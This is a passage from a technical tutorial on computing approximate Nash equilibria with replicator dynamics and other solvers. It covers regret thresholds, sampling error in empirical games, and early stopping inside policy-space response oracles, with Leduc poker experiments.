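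The new term pulls every ratio back toward one. In matching pennies, small deviations shrink as e^(−τt). A simultaneous linear update drifts outward at a rate of about α/2 per unit of time, so τ has to be larger than that rate.

The target is now an equilibrium of the altered game. There, a player who switches to a pure strategy loses the entropy bonus and cannot gain overall, so the player's regret in the original game is at most the bonus, which is at most τ log k. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 with ten strategies, τ can be no larger than 0.0043, and convergence at a rate of τ is then slow. In zero-sum games, methods of this kind need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)/ε to reach an ε-equilibrium, according to Cai and colleagues. The user must choose τ in advance to suit ε. Lowering τ gradually during the run avoids that choice, but the known guarantee then improves only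 as T^(−1/4).

A mutation term makes each player drift slightly toward the uniform mixture:

dσᵢ(s)/dt = σᵢ(s)[uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)] + μ[1/k − σᵢ(s)]

At any rest point this rate is zero, and dividing by σᵢ(s) shows that strategy s earns μ[1 − 1/(kσᵢ(s))] more than the average. This is less than μ for every strategy, so each player's regret is below μ, regardless of the number of strategies. Mutation also stops probabilities from rounding to zero, which is useful in games where the run without mutation approaches the boundary.

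In a zero-sum game, either term can be small. In Shapley's game, τ must exceed 1/2 to stop small deviations from growing. The method then guarantees only that regret is at most τ log 3, which is above 0.55 and almost worthless as a bound. The true regret at the rest point is zero, but only because the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, which neither term shifts. In a less symmetric game, a term strong enough to stop the cycle may leave the run far from any equilibrium. A program can then lower τ or μ in stages, starting each stage from the last result and checking regret in the original game, until the run starts to cycle again.

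### Switching to another solver

For a two-player zero-sum game, the simplest option is to abandon the dynamics and use linear programming, which finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Two classical methods work for other two-player games.

Support enumeration tries each possible pair of supports, the sets of strategies that the two players use with positive probability. For each pair, it solves the linear equations that give every strategy in a player's support the same expected payoff, then checks that the probabilities are positive and that no unused strategy has a higher payoff. In a nondegenerate game, the two supports have the same size at any equilibrium, so there are 19 pairs to try when each player has three strategies, 184,755 with ten, and about 138 billion with twenty. The method finds every equilibrium of a small game. In Shapley's game, solving the equations for the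 pair in which both players use all their strategies gives the equilibrium directly.

The Lemke-Howson algorithm looks for an equilibrium without trying all the pairs. At an equilibrium, each pure strategy is either unused or a best reply. The algorithm relaxes this requirement for one strategy and follows the path of points that satisfy it for all the others. It moves along the path from corner to corner, as the simplex method does in linear programming. In a nondegenerate game the path always ends at an equilibrium, though it can take exponentially many steps. Relaxing the requirement for a different strategy sometimes leads to a different equilibrium.

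With three or more players, the indifference conditions involve products of probabilities, so neither method applies in this form. For large symmetric games, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman use gradient descent on a measure of regret, which is the sum of the amounts by which pure strategies beat the current mixture. This sum is zero exactly when the mixture is an equilibrium, and each step changes the mixture in the direction that lowers the sum fastest.

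Gradient descent on regret can find equilibria that repel replicator runs. In the stag hunt, regret peaks when a third of the population hunts stag. If half the population hunts stag at the start, gradient descent moves away from that peak to the mixed equilibrium at 2/3, while the replicator run converges to everyone hunting hare. However, gradient descent can get stuck at a profile where regret is above zero but every small move raises it.

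Wiedenbeck and Brinkman timed replicator dynamics and gradient descent on symmetric games with four, six and eight strategies, using 100 starts and 1,000 iterations. Gradient descent consistently took about ten times as long, mainly because it needs the derivative of every strategy's payoff with respect to every probability. In one game with 100 players and three strategies, both methods found the same three equilibria, replicator dynamics found two more, and gradient descent found six others. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman recommend running both methods and merging the results that pass a regret check. They found fictitious play ineffective on large symmetric games.

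For games with many strategies, they suggest searching for equilibria with small supports. The program solves the game restricted to a few strategies, checks whether any excluded strategy would do better against that solution, and if so replaces a weaker strategy with it.

According to Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, algorithms that should always succeed, such as simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method, are many orders of magnitude slower. Implementations of these algorithms can also fail. Gambit, a widely used software package, includes both, but *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) describes its solvers as incomplete and reports that they often left a large share of test games unsolved.

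Published error rates for iterative methods mostly concern relatives of replicator dynamics. *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that, in a variety of games, fictitious play came closer to equilibrium than counterfactual regret minimisation, a method common in poker programs. But *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization* (2022) reported that fictitious play still had an average error of 0.056 in three-player games with ten strategies per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. In games like these, a replicator search will probably often miss a threshold of 0.01, whatever the cap.

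Success rates are comparable only if studies define success the same way. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) counts a replicator run as converged if, over the last fifth of its steps, each player's most likely strategy kept gaining probability and the others kept losing it. A run that spirals into a mixed equilibrium fails this test, although it would meet any regret threshold. But a run can pass with a regret of 1 if rounding has set the probability of a profitable strategy to zero.

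## What a low-regret profile does and does not establish

If a run meets its regret threshold λ, no player could gain more than λ by deviating alone in the game that the program searched. The profile may still be far from any equilibrium, and some of its strategies may not be reasonable choices. If the program searched an empirical game, with estimated payoffs and a limited set of strategies, regret in the full game may be higher.

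### Low regret far from equilibrium

Consider a two-player game in which each player gets 1 if the other cooperates, plus 0.01 for defecting.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.01 |
| **Defect** | 1.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Defecting always earns a player 0.01 more than cooperating, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which gives them 0.01 each. At the uniform profile, each player expects 0.505 and could gain 0.005 by switching to defection. Total regret across both players is 0.01, so a program that starts there with λ = 0.02 stops before its first update and returns the uniform profile, where each player's expected payoff is about fifty times the equilibrium payoff.

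Every profile of this game meets a regret threshold of 0.02, even though that is only about 2% of the payoff range. If the players cooperate with probabilities x and y, total regret is 0.01(x + y), which is at most 0.02. It reaches 0.02 when both players always cooperate, so that profile meets the threshold too.

Lower thresholds bring the profile closer to the equilibrium, but the run takes a long time to meet them. The figures below are for the exponential update from the uniform start, with α = 0.1.

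| Threshold λ | Steps | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | about 2,900 | 0.05 | 0.060 |
| 0.0001 | about 5,300 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

According to *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, one drawback of ε-equilibria is that they may be much better than any exact equilibrium on the property the analyst wants to study. The uniform profile is a badly wrong prediction here if the players pursue gains of 0.01. If they ignore such gains, it is as good a prediction as any other profile, and the game gives no basis for predicting their play. The paper also points out that a few players who are sensitive to small losses can make an approximate equilibrium unstable, so it may be hard to find one ε that suits a large population.

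In any fixed game, a low enough regret threshold guarantees that a profile is close to an equilibrium. Otherwise there would be a sequence of profiles whose regret went to zero while they all stayed at least some distance d > 0 from every equilibrium. A subsequence would converge to a profile with zero regret. That profile would be an equilibrium, but it would also be at least d from every equilibrium, which is impossible. This argument doesn't show how low the threshold must be, which depends on the payoffs. In the example, each player's probability of cooperating is at most 100λ, but if the bonus for defecting were 0.0001, the bound would be 10,000λ.

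The regret threshold needed to guarantee that a profile is close to an equilibrium can be far smaller with three or more players than with two. In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) prove that for every two-player game and every distance, a threshold with only polynomially many digits guarantees that a profile is within that distance of an equilibrium. With three players, a profile can be at a distance of almost 1 from the only equilibrium even when its regret is doubly exponentially small, about 1/2^(2^n). Distance is the largest difference in any one probability, so it cannot exceed 1.

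One of their constructions, with four players, helps to explain this. In equilibrium, two of the first player's probabilities are proportional to the results of a long calculation. The fourth player earns 1 for matching the first player's choice, so should pick whichever of these two strategies the first player uses more often. Because the calculation can square a number repeatedly, the two probabilities can differ by as little as about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, the result of squaring 1/2 ten times. A fourth player who picks the wrong strategy then has almost no regret, but plays the right strategy with probability zero instead of the equilibrium probability of one.

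Conversely, a profile close enough to an equilibrium always has low regret. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows this for games with n strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. If every equilibrium probability is cut to P binary digits and each player's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, each player's regret is at most 3n/2^P. For ten strategies and twenty digits, the bound is about 0.00003.

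In a two-player game, a user can often check for a nearby equilibrium with one step of support enumeration, solving the indifference equations for the strategies that have substantial probability. If the solution is an exact equilibrium, the user can easily measure its distance from the returned profile. For the uniform profile above, the equations have no solution because defecting always earns more than cooperating. In a game with three or more players, all the equilibria may have irrational probabilities.

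Balcan and Braverman (2010) study two-player games whose equilibria move only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. They show that in these games their algorithm's approximate equilibria are close to true ones, even if the algorithm is given only a perturbed copy of the payoffs. The cooperation game lacks this stability, because lowering the payoff for defecting by 0.02 would make cooperation the dominant strategy.

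### Leftover probability on poor strategies

A run from an interior start never removes a strategy, so when it stops, even very poor strategies still have some probability. Regret limits how much. If player i's best reply earns b, the player's regret is the average amount by which their strategies fall short of it:

regretᵢ(σ) = Σₛ σᵢ(s) [b − uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ)]

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. A strategy that falls short by g contributes g times its probability, so its probability is at most regret/g. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all strategies that fall short by g or more.

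With a regret of 0.01, for example, strategies that fall short of the best response's payoff by at least 0.5 have a combined probability of at most 2%, but strategies that fall short by 0.02 can have a combined probability of one half. In the cooperation game, cooperating falls short by 0.01 and each player's regret at the uniform profile is 0.005. This limits the probability of cooperation to at most one half, which is its probability in that profile.

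A stricter form of approximate equilibrium, the ε-well-supported equilibrium, requires every strategy that a player uses with positive probability to earn within ε of that player's best reply. *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (2013) motivates this definition by noting that in an ordinary ε-equilibrium, a player may still use a strategy that is arbitrarily far from a best reply. Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium, because if each strategy's shortfall is at most ε, so is their average, but an ε-equilibrium need not be ε-well-supported.

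The two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting, regret approaches zero during a run. But the profile is never an ε-well-supported equilibrium for any ε below 1, because cooperation keeps a positive probability. Even a change as small as lowering that probability from 10⁻⁹ to zero gives an exact equilibrium. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) notes that a small change in strategies changes regret only a little but can change the well-supported measure a lot.

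The small probabilities left on poor strategies are harmless for many purposes. They matter if someone will play the mixed strategy and must avoid even an occasional very poor choice, or if an analyst uses the support to predict which strategies will survive.

A program can remove poor strategies from the profile and scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Chen, Deng and Teng prove that this works in two-player games with payoffs from 0 to 1 if neither player's regret exceeds ε²/8:

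1. Remove every strategy that falls short of the best reply by ε/2 or more. By the limit above, these strategies have a combined probability of at most ε/4 for each player.
2. Scale up the rest. This moves at most ε/4 of a player's probability, so it changes each of the opponent's payoffs by at most ε/4, and the difference between any two of them by at most ε/2.
3. Each surviving strategy fell short by less than ε/2 before the change, so it now falls short by less than ε.

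To guarantee that every remaining strategy is within 0.1 of the best reply, regret must first fall to 0.00125, and to guarantee that every one is within 0.01, it must fall to 0.0000125. For n players, *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) gives a conversion from an ε-equilibrium to a well-supported one whose error is of order n√ε.

Users will often prefer to prune a profile and then recompute its regret, which takes one more evaluation of the payoffs, because pruning one player's strategies can change the other players' best responses. Suppose the row player uses up with probability 0.99 and down with probability 0.01, and up always earns 0.05 more. The column player earns 0.5 from left in either case, while right earns 0.495 against up and 1 against down. Right then earns 0.50005 on average, so a column player who always chooses right has no regret, and the total regret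 is the row player's 0.0005. If the program removes down, right earns only 0.495 and the column player's regret becomes 0.005. The pruned profile has ten times the total regret of the original and fails a threshold of 0.001 that the original met.

It is safer to remove strategies because their payoffs are low than because they are rare. When replicator dynamics spiral outward in rock-paper-scissors, the best reply near a corner is a strategy that has almost disappeared.

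### Errors in the estimated payoffs

If the payoffs come from simulation, low regret in the empirical game could partly reflect sampling error. Suppose each player's estimated payoff û is within δ of the true payoff u at every pure profile. The same bound then holds at mixed profiles, because an expected payoff is a weighted average of payoffs at pure profiles, and averaging cannot increase the largest error.

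Now let σ be an ε-equilibrium of the empirical game. For any strategy s that player i might switch to,

uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ≤ [ûᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) + δ] − [ûᵢ(σ) − δ] ≤ ε + 2δ

The profile is therefore an (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium of the true game over the same strategies. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this proof. The error counts twice because the estimate may be too high for the current strategy and too low for the alternative. If the true payoffs are 0.45 for the current strategy and 0.55 for the alternative, but both estimates are 0.50, estimated regret is zero and true regret is 0.1, which is 2δ for δ = 0.05.

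The argument also works in the other direction, and *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) states both. Every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the empirical game, so a user who keeps only profiles with estimated regret well below 2δ may discard a true equilibrium.

Hoeffding's inequality determines how many simulations are enough. If each simulated result lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of m independent results misses the true mean by more than δ is at most 2e^(−2mδ²). A two-player game with ten strategies each has 100 pure profiles and 200 payoffs. The probability that at least one of the 200 averages misses by more than δ is at most 200 times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

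m = ln(2 × 200/0.05) / (2δ²)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 1,800 simulations per profile, or 180,000 in all. A single payoff would need about 740, so covering all 200 at once takes only 2.4 times as many. Reducing δ to 0.01 increases the number much more, to about 45,000 simulations per profile.

The formula uses the range of individual simulation results, not the range of average payoffs. If average payoffs lie between 0 and 1 but single simulations can give anything from −10 to 10, the formula requires 400 times as many simulations.

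With δ = 0.05, a threshold of 0.01 on each player's regret guarantees a true regret of at most 0.11. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 reduces this bound only to 0.101, while doubling the number of simulations at the original threshold reduces it to about 0.081. Once the threshold is well below 2δ, more simulations are a better use of computing time than further updates.

Bennett's inequality can require far fewer simulations than Hoeffding's because it uses the actual variance, while Hoeffding's allows for the largest possible variance. If results between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, about 190 simulations per profile are enough in the example, instead of 1,800. If the variance is as large as possible, Bennett's inequality requires slightly more simulations than Hoeffding's. Users who do not know the variance can estimate it from the same simulations, but the margin is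 then somewhat wider.

A program can also stop simulating profiles that are unlikely to matter. Mishra and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this kind gave a guarantee only for exact equilibria of the empirical game. This seriously limits its use with a replicator search, which usually returns an approximate equilibrium. One of their methods also covers approximate mixed equilibria. In some experiments, their methods needed up to 50% fewer simulations than the previous best method for results of similar quality.

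These guaranteed bounds can be far above a particular profile's true regret. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, a small auction game with 20 simulations per profile, the known variance guarantees only that payoff errors are at most about 5.63. An exact equilibrium of the empirical game could therefore have a true regret of up to 11.3, but the one in the example had a true regret of 0.01.

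Bootstrapping gives a more realistic estimate. For each profile, the program draws 20 results at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and averages them to make a new version of the game. It then calculates the original solution's regret in that version. In the auction, fifty repetitions gave an average regret of 0.24, and 95% of the values were at most 0.72. But bootstrapping has no comparable guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be overoptimistic when the results are skewed or include outliers. For instance, 200 simulations have about an 82% chance of missing a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs, and if they miss it, resampling them cannot reveal it.

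The original data also tend to understate the chosen profile's regret, because a search for low regret favours profiles that sampling error makes look better than they are. The bound for all 200 payoffs at once allows for this, but a confidence interval for only the chosen profile does not. Wellman and colleagues report an experiment on 100 random auctions in which many pure profiles falsely appeared to be approximate equilibria at 100 simulations per profile. The number of false equilibria fell steadily as the simulations increased to 1,000.

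Running new simulations avoids this selection effect and can take fewer simulations than estimating the whole table more precisely. In the game with ten strategies each, the user fixes the profile, simulates each of the 20 pure strategies against the opponent's mixture, and calculates both players' regrets from the 20 average payoffs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,340 simulations per strategy make all 20 averages accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The total is about 27,000 simulations, compared with 180,000 for the whole table.

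### Strategies missing from the game

Suppose an empirical version of rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper. Both players choosing paper is then a strict equilibrium with no regret. If the analyst adds scissors, each player could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to it.

Adding strategies to a game can never lower the regret of an existing profile, because the profile's own payoffs stay the same while the best alternative comes from a larger set. Apart from sampling error, a profile's regret in an empirical game is therefore a lower bound on its regret in the full game, and may be far below it.

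Wellman and colleagues describe how to test a profile against strategies outside its support when the analyst has simulated only part of a game. The profile is a candidate if it is an ε-equilibrium among the strategies in its support and no deviation tested so far gains more than ε. For each strategy on the analyst's list that is outside the support, the analyst simulates the profiles in which one player uses it and everyone else uses strategies from the support. If deviating to any of these strategies gains more than ε against the candidate, the candidate is refuted. Otherwise, it is confirmed.

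With ten interchangeable players and six strategies, the full table has 3,003 profiles, but checking a candidate that mixes two strategies requires only 51, with 11 for the support and 10 for each of the other four strategies. If a third strategy remains in the mixture, even with a probability of 0.0001, the number rises to 231, so pruning such strategies before the check is worthwhile.

When a strategy refutes a candidate, adding that strategy to the support, solving the larger game and testing again may not produce a confirmed candidate. In one example from Wellman and colleagues, three players choose among A, B and C. Everyone choosing A is the equilibrium when only A and B are available, but C is a better reply. Everyone choosing B is the equilibrium with B and C, but A is a better reply, and everyone choosing C is the equilibrium with A and C, but B is a better reply. The equilibrium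 of the full game uses all three strategies, and finding it requires simulating the one remaining profile, in which each player chooses a different strategy. The procedure must then extend the game in some other way, if necessary until it has covered every profile. Even that guarantees a confirmed candidate only if the solver always finds an equilibrium of each smaller game, so replicator dynamics alone are not enough.

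A regret check covers only the strategies on the list. In a simulated market, the full game may allow any trading program, and nobody can test them all. An analyst can search for a profitable deviation, for example by training a program against the candidate profile. The gain from any such deviation is a lower bound on regret in the full game, but a search that finds none may have missed one. The next section describes what Wang and Wellman found when they measured full-game regret after stopping runs early.

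Analysts sometimes also reduce the number of profiles by using an empirical game with fewer players than the full game, each standing for many. Wellman and colleagues note that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, although one such method has been reasonably accurate in a range of natural games. In one study, games with four or six players represented financial markets with up to 216 agents, and according to statistical checks, the reduction added little regret relative to the variability of the models.

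### Reporting the result

A report should give the profile, the expected payoffs and the payoff range, so that readers can judge whether the regret is small. It should also give each player's regret and the total, and state whether the run met its threshold or reached its cap. If the user pruned the profile, the report should give these figures for the pruned version and add the largest shortfall among the remaining strategies. Reporting expected payoffs at two or three thresholds would reveal a case like the cooperation game.

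For an empirical game, the report should also state the number of simulations per profile, the margin of error with its confidence level, and whether the final check used new simulations. It should list the strategies tested as deviations and mention any reduction in the number of players.

For a two-player game with ten strategies each and payoffs from 0 to 1, the main part of such a report might read: "The run met a total-regret threshold of 0.01 after 640 updates. After pruning, the larger of the two players' regrets is 0.006, and every remaining strategy earns within 0.04 of the best reply's payoff. With 95% confidence, all payoff estimates are within 0.05 of their true values, so neither player could gain more than 0.106 by switching to any of the ten strategies, which are the only ones we tested."

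## Stopping early on purpose while strategies are being generated

The loose thresholds described so far save computing time but give a less accurate profile. Wang and Wellman run replicator dynamics inside a procedure that builds an empirical game one strategy at a time. They use a loose threshold because they found that this procedure works better when each run stops well short of equilibrium.

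### Policy-space response oracles

Many games have too many strategies to list. In poker, for example, a pure strategy specifies an action for every combination of cards and bets that a player might see. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which start with very few strategies and train more as they are needed:

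1. Give each player one strategy, such as choosing every action at random.
2. Estimate the payoffs of every pure profile by simulation. This produces an empirical game.
3. Choose a profile of the empirical game, usually a mixed one, as the training target.
4. For each player, train a new strategy to earn as much as possible while the other players follow the target.
5. Add the new strategies to the game and go back to step 2, simulating only the profiles that include a new strategy.

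The opponents' mixtures stay fixed during step 4, so each player faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. In each practice game, the program draws the opponents' strategies from the target.

Step 3 can use any method of choosing a target, and some choices reproduce older algorithms. If the target is each player's latest strategy, the loop is iterated best response. If it gives every strategy equal weight, the loop is essentially fictitious play. If it is an exact Nash equilibrium of the empirical game, the loop is the double oracle algorithm.

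### How training against an exact equilibrium can overfit

An equilibrium often gives many strategies zero probability. A new strategy trained against that equilibrium never faces them, so it gets no reward for playing well against them. Lanctot and colleagues argue that in zero-sum games the new strategies therefore cannot generalise to situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. In other games, the new strategies also overfit to whichever equilibrium the solver happened to find.

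Wang and Wellman constructed a symmetric two-player game that shows how much this can matter. It has 1,000 strategies, and each player gets 100 if both use strategy 1,000. The table gives the payoffs from four of the strategies against the first two.

| | Against strategy 1 | Against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 0 | 0 |
| **Strategy 2** | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| **Strategy 3** | 0 | 0.2 |
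| **Strategy 1,000** | 0.005 | 0.199 |

The double oracle algorithm starts with strategy 1 and adds strategy 2, the best reply to it. Strategy 2 always earns more than strategy 1, so the only equilibrium of the two-strategy game is for both players to use strategy 2. The best reply to that is strategy 3, which beats strategy 1,000 by just 0.001. The algorithm keeps adding strategies one by one and takes about a thousand rounds to reach the last.

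If the target instead mixes strategies 1 and 2 equally, strategy 1,000 earns 0.102 and strategy 3 earns 0.1, so the loop adds strategy 1,000 immediately. A probability slightly above 1/6 on strategy 1 would be enough to cause this jump.

Wang and Wellman designed the game to have a long path, so it doesn't show how common such paths are. But they cite a 2009 study by Julian Schvartzman and Wellman in which the double oracle algorithm sometimes approached equilibrium so slowly that even adding random strategies sped it up considerably.

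### A minimum probability or a regret threshold

Lanctot and colleagues addressed overfitting with projected replicator dynamics. Whenever a step takes some probability below a floor, the program replaces the mixture with the nearest one that has no probability below the floor. The floor is γ/k, where k is the number of strategies and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With γ = 0.4 and ten strategies, every strategy keeps a probability of at least 4%, so a new strategy plays against each of an opponent's existing strategies in at least one of every 25 practice games on average.

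Wang and Wellman's regularised replicator dynamics stop each run when total regret reaches the threshold λ or the run reaches the iteration cap. Strategies lose probability gradually, so stopping early leaves some probability on all of them, even though the method sets no minimum.

How much probability a strategy keeps depends on its payoffs. If its payoff has been lower than another strategy's by an average of g over a run of length T, its probability is e^(−gT) times the other's. After ten units of time, a strategy that trails by 0.1 still has 37% of the other's probability, while one that trails by 1 has less than 0.005%. Early stopping therefore keeps competitive strategies in the training mixture and almost removes poor ones, whereas a probability floor protects both equally.

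Changing the threshold λ moves the loop between two older methods. If λ is at least the total regret of the uniform profile, the run stops immediately and the loop becomes fictitious play. If λ is close to zero and the dynamics converge, the loop is close to double oracle.

Either method can find the shortcut in the 1,000-strategy game. When the game contains strategies 1 and 2, the uniform profile has a total regret of 0.0555. Any λ above about 0.03 stops the run early enough for strategy 1,000 to be the best reply, while a smaller λ leads to strategy 3. A floor with γ = 0.4 keeps strategy 1 at a probability of 0.2, which also leads to strategy 1,000.

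Wang and Wellman prove that their loop still ends with an approximate equilibrium of a finite full game if training finds exact best replies and every run reaches the regret threshold λ. Each round either adds a strategy or finds that every player's best reply to the target is already in the empirical game. Because the full game has finitely many strategies, the second case must eventually occur. The empirical game then contains the most profitable deviations, so the target's total regret is at most λ in the full game too.

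Double oracle has a stronger guarantee because it ends with an exact equilibrium, but in a large game either loop will probably run out of computing budget first. Wang and Wellman suggest switching to exact equilibria late in the process if precision matters. The final empirical game may also contain profiles with much lower regret than the last training target, so that game is worth solving more accurately at the end.

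### The 2023 experiments

Wang and Wellman's most detailed tests use Leduc poker, which has a deck of six cards, one private card per player, one public card and two rounds of betting. In the two-player version a player can lose at most 13 chips. They trained each new strategy over 10,000 games with a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and estimated each payoff by averaging 1,000 simulations. The game is small enough to calculate regret against all possible strategies.

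In the two-player version, regularised replicator dynamics reached low full-game regret faster than fictitious play, double oracle and projected replicator dynamics. Wang and Wellman also tried stopping runs after a fixed number of updates, but even the best result from this was worse than with the regret threshold. A fixed number suits some empirical games better than others because the number of updates needed to meet the threshold, with a minimum of 10,000 per run, peaked in the middle of strategy generation.

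Of the values of λ tested between 0 and 0.6, 0.35 gave the best result. Final regret fell and then rose as λ increased, although every plotted value did better than double oracle. This pattern makes sense if too small a λ causes overfitting and too large a λ produces targets that barely depend on the payoffs.

The large margin over projected replicator dynamics doesn't show whether early stopping beats a substantial floor, because Wang and Wellman set the floor at only 10⁻¹⁰. Lanctot and colleagues had found that γ = 0.4 worked best for reducing regret in Leduc poker, using a parallel variant of the loop. With 50 strategies, that would be a floor of 0.008, 80 million times higher. The 2023 baseline also ran for up to 100,000 steps of size 0.001, or 100 units of time, long enough for a strategy that trails by 0.2 to lose almost all its probability. The experiment therefore mainly compares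 stopping early with stopping late.

Comparing methods by full-game regret can also conflate the quality of the strategies that a loop has generated with the quality of the profile chosen from them. To control for this, Wang and Wellman applied the same final solver to every method's empirical games. Their method still improved faster than double oracle and projected replicator dynamics, which suggests that it had generated better strategies.

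For three-player Leduc poker they set λ to 0.6. With 50 strategies per player, the full payoff table has 125,000 profiles. To avoid simulating all of them, they first searched for an exact equilibrium in a partly filled table, starting from the newest strategies and adding profitable deviations. They then ran regularised replicator dynamics on the strategies in that equilibrium's support. The search needed 112,290 profiles, about 10% fewer than the full table. Early stopping still helped, even though it could only spread probability within the support.

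The other experiments cover a wider range of games but have weaker designs:

- **Board games.** With λ = 0.5, the method converged faster than fictitious play and double oracle in Hex, Connect Four, Misère Tic-Tac-Toe and a small version of Go. These were payoff matrices that earlier researchers had distilled from the full games, so the program looked up best replies instead of training them. All methods started from the same poor strategies. The process was deterministic, so there were no repeated runs to show how much the results depend on the starting strategies.
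- **Network security.** An attacker and a defender compete over a network of 100 nodes, with up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of nodes to attack or defend. Wang and Wellman trained 125 varied strategies in advance and treated those as the whole game. Averaged over five random starts, their method converged faster than fictitious play and double oracle, with less variance. This doesn't establish how the resulting profiles would perform against strategies outside the 125.
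- **Bargaining.** Two players have up to ten rounds to divide a set of items, each knowing only their own valuations. With λ = 0.3, the method produced empirical games whose solutions had higher combined payoffs than those from four alternatives. Two of these, from *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021), train against correlated profiles. There were only five runs per method, with standard deviations from 0.60 to 2.49 in a game where each player values all the items together at 10. Higher combined payoffs also don't imply lower regret.

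One research group ran all these tests and chose λ separately for different games. In two-player Leduc poker, it chose the best λ using the same game on which it reported the result. A new user would have to find a good λ without knowing the answer, though the broad range of values that beat double oracle suggests a rough choice may be enough. The training method may also matter, since the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) notes that the choice of target and the objective used to train the new strategies jointly affect performance.

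### Lower regret in the full game

Wang and Wellman attribute their results to regret in the full game, where they found that a truncated profile usually has lower regret than an exact equilibrium of the empirical game, even though its regret in the empirical game is higher. In two-player Leduc poker, the truncated profile's full-game regret was much lower after every round. The same was true when they generated the strategies with double oracle, so the pattern does not depend on having trained against truncated profiles in earlier rounds.

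Rock-paper-scissors without scissors, from the previous section, shows how this can happen. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, paper always scores 1 more than rock, so a run from the uniform profile moves both players toward paper. The table gives one player's regret at several points during the run.

| Probability of paper | Regret without scissors | Regret with scissors | Best reply in the full game |
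|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Paper |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Paper or scissors |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Scissors |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Scissors |

Regret in the two-strategy game falls throughout the run, but regret in the full game falls only until paper has probability 2/3. After that it rises, because scissors does well against a player who almost always plays paper. Stopping somewhat early therefore gives a profile more robust to scissors, the missing strategy.

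But the same example shows that low full-game regret alone doesn't make a good training target. If λ is above 2/3, the run stops while paper is still the best reply. Paper is already in the game, so the loop ends without finding scissors. Scissors is the best reply to the exact equilibrium of the two-strategy game, even though that equilibrium's full-game regret is three times the minimum.

Wang and Wellman recognised this problem and tested it by always training against the profile with the lowest full-game regret. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller card game, this method converged slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points. In a constructed zero-sum game, the benefit varied with the starting point. In Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, the method could be slower than both double oracle and projected replicator dynamics. They concluded that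 minimising full-game regret is not the best way to choose a training target, but they did not compare it directly with regularised replicator dynamics.

They suggest that the lowest-regret profile often changes little when a new strategy enters the game, so training keeps producing similar strategies. In their 1,000-strategy game, after the first round, the profile where both players use strategy 1 has a total full-game regret of about 0.022, compared with 0.149 for the even mixture and 0.2 for the equilibrium. The best reply to strategy 1 is already in the game, and adding the best strategy from outside, strategy 500, leaves the lowest-regret profile unchanged. With the even mixture, the next strategy added is strategy 1,000.

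The evidence therefore supports a link between full-game regret and good training targets, but not a complete causal explanation. Early stopping also trains a new strategy against a wider range of opponents, which could itself both produce better strategies and lower the target's full-game regret. Separating the effects of regret and mixing would require targets with equal full-game regret but different amounts of mixing. Wang and Wellman also tried another kind of softened target, a quantal response equilibrium, in which better strategies are more likely but none has zero probability. It showed some promise in Leduc poker but diverged slightly toward the end.

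### Later tests and rival solvers

Several recent papers that discuss or compare training targets do not test early stopping at a regret threshold. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) adapts PSRO to settings where the program has only a fixed set of recorded games and cannot simulate more. It modifies replicator dynamics to use pessimistic estimates of regret. With 2,000 recorded games of random play, training against the modified dynamics gave an average full-game regret of 1.66, compared with 3.15 for ordinary replicator dynamics. With 500 recorded games, there was almost no difference. The paper also defines a version that stops at a threshold but leaves it out of the experiments, partly to avoid tuning λ.

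*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) presents a method for two-player zero-sum games that avoids solving each empirical game from scratch. The method continues one run of the exponential update as the game grows, and gives each new strategy the probability weight it would have had if it had been present from the start. The program can work out this weight with little computation from the strategy's payoff against the opponent's average strategy.

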